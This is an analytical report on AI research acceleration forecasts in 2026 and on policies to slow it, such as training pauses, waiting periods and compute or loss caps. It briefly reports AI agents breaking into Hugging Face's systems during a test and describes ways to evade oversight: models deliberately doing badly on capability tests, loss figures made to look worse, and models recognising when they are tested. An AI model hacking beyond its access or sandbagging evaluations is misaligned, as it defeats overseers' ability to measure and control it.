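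Whether each doubling of ability then takes less time than the last depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits within 30 months. If each takes 20% longer, the tenth alone takes 31 months. In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from SAR to far beyond human ability in months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more chips.

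### From coding speed to a date

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when AC would arrive, but nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

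An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. On these estimates, reaching AC takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows vary these inputs within the range the forecasters discuss.

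| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | May 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

No one has observed the uplift at AC, but the result is not very sensitive to it. Today's uplift matters much more and is hard to measure. The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, since programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. An earlier survey gave 1.25, but that was the median among 30 especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, so comparing the two may give the wrong growth rate. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

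The full model gives earlier dates than this formula because AI also speeds up the research that increases uplift. In August, the three forecasters' median dates for AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070.

Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share a simulation of compute and research. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had already seen what the simple uplift formula gave.

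### Curves that reach infinity

The original model behind *AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that date is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months after the start, whether models begin with a time horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. This is a good reason to distrust the curve far from the data.

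The choice of curve can also matter more than the choice of milestone. Suppose the time horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes 3.5 months. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, in 26 months and 125 years of work in 50 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches those milestones in 19 and 27 months and becomes infinite after 35. Several years of noisy data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

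The AI Futures Project's defence is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. AI's time horizon would then be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards if AI is to surpass people at everything. It doesn't show that the bend has started, or that 10% is the right figure.

Using uplift avoids much of the problem, because AC then corresponds to a finite number that programmers can at least estimate. But forecasts still depend heavily on modeling choices like these. Lifland's median for full coding automation was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, mid-2032 in December 2025, and January 2030 in August 2026. The move to 2032 came mainly from changes to the model of AI-assisted research, and much less from new data.

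### The pace multiplier

At a pace multiplier of 1.7, research that would take a year without AI help takes about seven months.

Making staff 1.7 times as productive has a much smaller effect, because they still share a limited supply of compute and wait for the same experiments. Researchers disagree widely about how much smaller. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, used a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which researchers who work seven times as fast make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a 40-fold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40-fold speed-up of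 labour would much more than double progress.

The table converts between the two kinds of speed-up, using the simplifying assumption that equal percentage increases in staff speed always give equal percentage increases in progress.

| Estimate | Staff speed-up needed for 1.7× progress | Progress if staff are 1.7× as productive |
|---|---|---|
| METR: 3.5× staff gives 2× progress | 2.6× | 1.34× |
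| Greenblatt's model: 7× gives 1.6× | 9× | 1.14× |
| Anthropic: about 40× gives 2× | 17× | 1.10× |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A researcher who finishes a task seven times faster doesn't necessarily produce seven times as much valuable research, because the extra work may be less important. METR's note raises the possibility that researchers write some of their extra code because it is fun.

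### The November 2026 update

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI, implies a pace multiplier of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues compared this with their August forecasts (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. The multiplier was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the forecasters had judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

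All of them now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo previously gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They compared several ways of estimating the date of SAR:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
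| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The date from the first method depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs, and the date from the ECI method depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips, so its results can't be evidence for that assumption.

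The forecasters got the February date by running the existing model many times and discarding the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most of the simulations they had kept.

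Filtering the simulations is risky when the model gave the observation a very low probability. Suppose there was a 4% chance that the multiplier would really be 1.7 or more. Suppose also that METR would produce an estimate like this one 60% of the time if the multiplier were that high and 10% of the time if it weren't. Given the estimate, the chance that the multiplier is that high would be only 20%. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 10%, the chance would be 56%. Filtering skips this calculation by treating the multiplier as known.

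The model's structure could also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered whether different inputs or changes to the model could explain why it had failed to predict the acceleration, but reached no firm conclusion. If the structure is wrong, choosing the simulations that match one number won't fix it. The simpler extrapolations that give dates in late 2027 and 2028 depend less on the model's structure, though most of them still rely on Anthropic's data or its staff's opinions.

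Other forecasters have also brought their dates forward, though not always as far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In February, before the evidence from Anthropic, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a date about five years later than the November forecast. That model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and its date could be too late if better taste makes research enormously more efficient.

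### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI having caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, since only the part caused by AI feeds back into research. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in experiment compute is a likely alternative cause, and METR did not rule it out. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also give them more chips, so the growth in experiments may account for much of what looks like the effect of AI.

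This gap in the evidence may not be large enough to change the forecast much. In Greenblatt's model, having twice the experimental compute that the trend implied makes progress 1.24 times as fast. If AI accounted for the rest of a doubling in pace, AI alone would still make progress 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli expects experiments to matter as much as AI, which would require Anthropic to have about three times the experimental compute that the trend implied.

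Tadepalli also argues that the reported speed-ups of individual researchers are implausible. Greenblatt's model implies that if each researcher worked seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep using frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that these answers correspond to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

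Asking people what they would give up is probably better than asking them for a multiple, which encourages them to recall the times AI helped most. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that can also write code, rather than with no AI. Their answers therefore leave out the help that GPT-5.2 would give. They also describe a different company from the one METR studied. A pace multiplier between 1.1 and 1.7 seems easier to defend than either endpoint, and most values in between would make SAR in early 2027 much less likely.

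Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind. Its newest Gemini models have caught up in public tests, even though the company reports less automation of its research than METR found at Anthropic. This evidence is weaker because a company can catch up by using more compute or adopting other companies' ideas.

### From AI research to other work

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI requires a further step that METR did not study. The forecasts assume that an AI that can do all AI research will soon learn to do other expert work. The AI Futures Project calls the model's conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".

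Tadepalli argues that people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't disagree mainly about this step. Those who expect it later often think progress will have to wait for data from outside AI research. A company can measure within hours whether a new algorithm lowers the loss, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a medical treatment was a good idea. METR's findings about Anthropic give sceptics no reason to change their minds about this.

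Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that such limits will slow progress but argues they won't stop it. Better algorithms let a model learn the same skill from less data, so AI researchers can make scarce data go further. These researchers will eventually have to produce data better than anything people have made, which reinforcement learning already does in some areas.

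That reply is most convincing for skills that a computer can score, such as mathematics. When the results of work take a year to appear, learning from a tenth as many examples helps a lot, but the first results still take a year. The gap between SAR and TED-AI could therefore be short for many office jobs and much longer for work that depends on slow feedback. Since TED-AI requires top-expert ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, its date depends on the important skills that AI takes longest to learn.

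### Time for experiments and training

A million automated researchers would soon run short of chips to test their ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls this the best objection to a rapid acceleration through software alone. It argues, however, that researchers can probably substitute thought for compute more easily in AI research than economists have found in other industries. For example, they could choose experiments more carefully or move to questions that need less compute. These changes would help them cope with a limit on the number of experiments, but wouldn't necessarily shorten each one.

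Training the improved model also takes time. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) begins with a simple calculation of how much this slows acceleration. Davidson roughly estimates that once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve the length of its training runs. It can do so by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten the run instead of improving the model. The pace then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

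Davidson also built a simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly and training runs are still long. The first column of the table gives the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of research. The other columns give the number of months until the model's equations reach infinity, which in reality would correspond to some physical limit.

| Doublings needed | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
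|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining doubles or triples the time here because the company hasn't had a chance to shorten its runs in advance. If automation arrives gradually, the 20% figure is more realistic. Both calculations assume that a run needing half the compute can finish in half the time. This may not hold once the length of a run depends on its sequential steps. On the other hand, neither calculation counts the gains a company can make by improving a model's tools, prompts and post-training without retraining it from scratch.

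In August 2026, AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run, which somewhat slowed the predicted acceleration. To allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence, Halstead also included a 25% chance that going from AC to TED-AI takes at least six months, even if the model predicts a faster transition.

These waits matter most for the earliest forecasts. The filtered model's median date of February 2027 is only about three months after the November update. That leaves time for six two-week experiments in a row, or for one training run of the length Davidson considers typical. For SAR to arrive by then, a company would need to have most of the necessary ideas already and start training almost immediately, unless it could reach SAR by improving a model it had already trained.

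## Training pauses, waiting periods and caps

The forecasts of SAR in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training over safety concerns, and their leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. Some of these limits are set in days, but a 42-day pause delays a capability by exactly 42 days only if all the work leading to it stops for 42 days and then resumes at its old speed.

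### What stops and what continues

A company can stop a training run, the experiments that lead to better algorithms, its purchases of chips, or the work of its staff. Many pauses stop only one of these. The delay to a later capability is:

delay = length of pause − work done during the pause − work caught up afterwards

The delay from a pause can be measured in days of progress at normal speed. Suppose a company stops its main training run for 42 days, and its other research continues at 90% of normal speed because researchers have to use an older model. The company does about 38 days' worth of research during the pause, so it falls about four days behind. If it later makes up two of those days, the delay is about two days.

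A pause can also cause a delay longer than itself if it interrupts something with a long lead time. Suppose a company cancels a new order for chips and places it again three months later, when the wait for delivery is six months longer. The chips then arrive nine months late.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after several of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

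OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had also paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Stopping evaluation can hold back trained models, because companies usually test a model before relying on it. To convert this pause into a delay, a forecaster would need to know how long it lasted and whether smaller experiments continued.

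METR staff were at Anthropic from August to October and still concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is only weak evidence that research continues during a training pause, because METR looked at about a year of progress, in which a few lost weeks would hardly show.

Anthropic's chief executive announced another delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

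The AI Futures Project's model estimates that this delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Losing two to three days in six weeks is equivalent to doing research 5–7% more slowly over that period.

The delay is so short because Anthropic can still run smaller experiments, improve its existing models and install new chips while it waits, and the postponed run can use the results. Suppose the run was going to take 90 days, the company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and its algorithms improve threefold a year. After a six-week wait, the company can train with 1.3 times as much effective compute per day. It could match the planned model in 69 days and finish 21 days late, or train for the full 90 days and get a better model 42 days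 late. In either case, later research depends only partly on the new model.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, releasing its next model six weeks late would use up half of it. The delay would hurt Anthropic commercially and may allow enough time to secure that model, but it would give society almost no extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive.

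A pretraining delay may also set the United States back less in a race with China than a comparison of release dates implies. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a lead of a few months in research. A delay doesn't reduce that compute, which becomes more valuable as AI takes over more research. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its compute and the United States can't.

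Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now spend the compute on post-training them. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If those researchers stay in their new jobs, the move could slow progress more than the delay does.

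### Why waiting periods compound

A waiting period restricts what a company can do with a model after training it, without restricting the training itself. Amodei proposes that for the first 60 to 90 days, companies should not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

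*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). The table combines these results with Lifland's median estimates for earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
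| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both results come from the same group's model, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60–90 day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

A waiting period, unlike a single pause, affects every generation of models. Researchers have to build each new model with the help of an older one, which delays the new model and every model it helps to build.

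A simplified equation, which is not the forecasters' own model, shows how this works. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of research is proportional to the ability, *A*, of the AI doing it. Without a wait, ability grows at a rate *r*:

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(*t*)

With a waiting period of *L* years, researchers have to use the model from *L* years ago:

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(*t* − *L*)

If ability settles into growing at a steady rate *s*, a model that is *L* years old has *e*<sup>−*sL*</sup> times the ability of the newest one. Therefore:

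*s* = *re*<sup>−*sL*</sup>

If *r* is 2 a year, ability grows 7.4-fold a year without a wait. A 60-day wait lowers *s* to about 1.55, or 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 60-day-old model has 77.5% of the newest model's ability, and 77.5% of 2 is 1.55.

This table shows how long the equation says various waits would delay an improvement in ability.

| Improvement | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
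|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 days | 37 days | 53 days |
| 10-fold | 31 days | 122 days | 175 days |
| 100-fold | 62 days | 244 days | 350 days |

The delay is longer for more distant milestones, which is also why the forecasters find longer delays for TED-AI than for SAR. A waiting period twice as long causes less than twice the delay, because when progress is slower, older models are less far behind the newest ones.

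A waiting period slows progress most when progress is fastest. If *r* were 10 a year, a 60-day wait would cut the growth rate to about 4.7. Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod" for this reason, after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. The equation probably exaggerates the effect before SAR, because people still do some of the research then and don't have to wait.

Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock object that waits of 60 to 90 days would not add that much time, because research continues with an only slightly worse model. The AI Futures Project has also suggested requiring companies to use models at least nine months old. In the simplified equation with *r* = 2, a nine-month wait delays a tenfold improvement by about 15 months.

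The effect of a waiting period also depends on its exact rules. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company start the waiting period by sending an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact parameters. During the wait, the company could keep training the checkpoint but could use it only for safety tests. The wait would last ten days at first and might later rise to 90.

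Under this proposal, the rule applies when a model is substantially better than the last one to complete its wait. If regulators instead compared each model with the one just before it, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. A 14-day wait adds only four days if it overlaps with ten days of testing that a company already does before using a model.

### Limits on compute, loss and capability

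A regulator could instead limit the compute a company uses for research, the pretraining loss of its models, or what the models can do. The table compares these limits with a waiting period.

| Limit | What can continue | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Training, and research with older models | Use the new model secretly, or call it a minor improvement |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Chip purchases, and research that needs few experiments | Label capabilities research as safety work, or use outside chips |
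| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning, better tools and the search for new algorithms | Make the loss look worse without making the model weaker |
| Tested capability | All development below the threshold | Make the model do badly on the tests |

**Research compute.** Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and moves most of it to serving customers.

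Greenblatt's model gives a rough idea of the immediate effect. Tadepalli (2026) writes it out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would slow software progress to 0.52 times its original speed, if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be larger in practice, because AI agents that help with the research would also need some of the 15%.

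The cap applies to a share of compute, so a company can still do more research by buying more chips. If its total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, its research compute returns to its level before the cap after about 15 months, and stays about 15 months behind where it would have been without the cap. This delay is close to Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate, although their calculation covers more than compute.

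Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration directly to AI, after accounting for the extra chips that a company gives to more productive researchers. This estimate makes limiting research compute look more effective, but a waiting period would still let a company run as many experiments as it likes.

In the economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't delay capabilities, but moving it from capabilities research does. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51% in the model's main version.

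To enforce a cap, auditors need to know what all the chips are doing. On the proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen suggest that companies log every job and publish a summary every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. They warn that a determined company could defeat basic checks but argue that stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%. If this meant that a company could hide research using 6% of its compute, a 15% cap would in effect be a 21% cap. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be 0.61 times as fast as before, instead of 0.52 times.

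Auditors need the same information to enforce a waiting period. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could break almost any limit on research by using chips that nobody monitors.

**Pretraining loss.** OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using loss as a shared measure of progress, and proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not go past a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

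The date when models would reach a limit like this depends on the rate of progress. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems when their loss was about 0.76. Lowering the loss to 0.69 would take about five months at the rate METR measured after February 2026, but about 19 months at the average rate since 2022.

A loss limit at least accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would not. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

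Kaplan sees three drawbacks to a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, a company can make its loss look worse with almost no downside, and a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous way to train models. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

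*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat such a limit. The company could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this, but might miss subtler changes to the data or the training objective.

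Even honestly reported figures can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which gives its models a lower loss per token. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a common limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could fairly easily make a shared test. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would also remove much of the difference.

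A harder problem is that post-training alone might turn an existing base model into SAR, which could then build more capable systems without crossing the loss limit. Larsen and colleagues think this is plausible, but they still support the limit as a first step, as long as an independent group enforces it and developers add other limits later.

Amodei wants governments to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule targets the danger more directly than a limit measured in days or chips. But companies and regulators would have to agree on what a model can do, and Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make test results less reliable.

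*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a related policy, a capability freeze, which bars models above a chosen level of ability from doing AI research. Unlike a waiting period, which only delays better models from joining the research, a freeze keeps them out until someone lifts it. In the simplified equation with *r* = 2, a freeze at today's level would make progress linear, so a tenfold improvement would take 4.5 years instead of 14 months. This calculation leaves out growth in chips and human research.

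According to the essay, compute caps are about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better. Caps slow progress immediately, while waiting periods and freezes bring more of their benefits in the long term, so combining them would be best if it were politically feasible.

### Catching up afterwards

The main argument against all these policies is that a company can build up unused resources during a slowdown, which researchers call an overhang, and use them quickly afterwards. A compute cap leaves chips the company can move back to research, a loss limit leaves algorithms it has discovered but not used, and a waiting period leaves a stronger model ready to start work. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

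Suppose a company stops all work on capabilities for six months, then works 50% faster than normal until it is back on its original schedule. The table shows how this affects milestones that it would otherwise have reached at different times.

| Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| Month 18 | Month 18 | none |

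The pause doesn't change when the company reaches the last milestone, but it provides extra time before the earlier ones. The disadvantage is that capabilities then change faster. The company reaches the second and third milestones four months apart instead of six, so people have less time to respond to the second before the third arrives.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the extra time gained earlier. That depends on when the time is most useful. Four extra months before a dangerous capability arrives could help a lot if developers use them to secure their models, but very little if they start that work only after the capability arrives.

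The company may also be unable to catch up completely, because extra chips can't make up for all the experiments it would have run in sequence. A stockpile of algorithms is easier to use quickly, especially if the company has already tested them at small scale. It is also easier to leak or steal, so a slowdown at one company could speed up its competitors. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

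AI progress can be sudden even without a slowdown. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* compares overhangs by their size and by how quickly developers can use them up. In this deliberately simple model, developing powerful AI sooner can make the later acceleration more gradual, but investing more to get there sooner probably makes it more abrupt.

Regulators can also lift a limit gradually. By Greenblatt's formula, raising a research-compute cap from 15% back to 64% all at once would make software progress 1.9 times as fast. Raising it in ten steps, each the same percentage increase, would speed up progress by only about 7% each time, and regulators could stop if a step caused problems.

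## Human response times in deployment

Waiting periods are deliberate, but people also slow AI systems down without meaning to. An agent can finish a task in ten minutes and then wait until the next morning for someone to read the result. It may need instructions before it starts, approval before it spends money, or a reply from a supplier who answers email twice a week. If no other work can proceed during these waits, they add directly to calendar time.

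### Five ten-minute stages

Suppose an agent does a job in five stages of ten minutes each. A person has to approve each stage before the next one starts, and checks the agent's work once a day, at 9 a.m. The agent starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, finishes the first stage at 9:10 and waits until Tuesday. The last approval comes on Saturday morning, five days after the start, though the agent has worked for only 50 minutes. If the person takes weekends off, the job takes a week.

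| Change | Length of the job |
|---|---|
| None | 5 days |
| The agent works ten times as fast | 5 days |
| Each stage takes 23 hours | 5 days |
| Each stage takes 25 hours | 10 days |
| The person approves at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. | 2 days 8 hours |
| The person approves only the finished job | 1 day |
| The person checks each stage with a one-in-five chance | about 1 day on average |
| The person sends back one submission in five | 6¼ days on average |

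If a person reviews the agent's work once a day, in the morning, the agent's speed matters only when it changes which morning the work is ready. Cutting each stage from 25 hours to 23 halves the length of the job, but cutting it further, even to one minute, saves no more time. Making fewer mistakes also shortens the job, because each rejected stage adds another day.

With random checks, completion times vary widely around the average. The job has a 33% chance of never being checked and finishing in 50 minutes, and a 26% chance of taking two days or more.

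The agent can do other jobs while it waits for approval, so slow approval doesn't necessarily reduce its total output, but every extra job gives people more to read.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 500 documents a day, each of which needs a five-minute check. Five people can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 120 working days, 2,400 documents are waiting and a new one takes five days to reach the front of the queue. The wait keeps growing until the company hires more reviewers, checks less, or accepts fewer documents.

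Waits can become long even before arrivals exceed capacity, because work comes in bursts. In the standard model of one reviewer, with random arrivals and random checking times:

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who can handle 100 items a day and receives 90 finishes each one an average of a tenth of a working day, or 48 minutes, after it arrives. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 99 a day, the average rises to a full working day.

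On arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal peer review, volunteers check submissions. Good papers can wait days or weeks because a fairly small group of authors sends in many poor ones, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault (2026). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

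arXiv first tried changing what it accepts and from whom. In late 2025 it stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. On 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

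The cap limits how many papers each person can submit, not the total, so about 20,200 people submitting two papers each could match September's 40,363 submissions. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit.

Hypotheses can also queue up if AI proposes them faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

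A longer list of untested hypotheses is less of a problem than a longer queue of submissions at arXiv. A laboratory can test its best ideas and ignore the rest, so its results may improve even if the list grows, but each arXiv author needs an answer about a particular paper.

### How long agents work alone

The best public measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides the agent's use into turns, which begin when it starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable over several months, according to the passage quoted by Latent Space. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

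That rise stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that people were learning to trust the agent with longer jobs, and that the models could already have worked alone for longer than people let them.

When an agent's turns are short, the person usually takes up most of the time. If someone spends three minutes reading the result of each 45-second turn and writing the next instruction, the agent works for only a fifth of the cycle. Making the agent ten times faster would shorten the cycle by 18%.

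Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They let the agent start, and they step in when something looks wrong, rather than approving every action in advance. This removes most of the routine waits, but someone still has to watch the agent.

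These figures are old by the standards of AI in 2026 and come from one company's programming tool. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026 found that programmers were still using the agent for an average of 20 hours a week, or half a working week.

### Does AI shorten whole projects?

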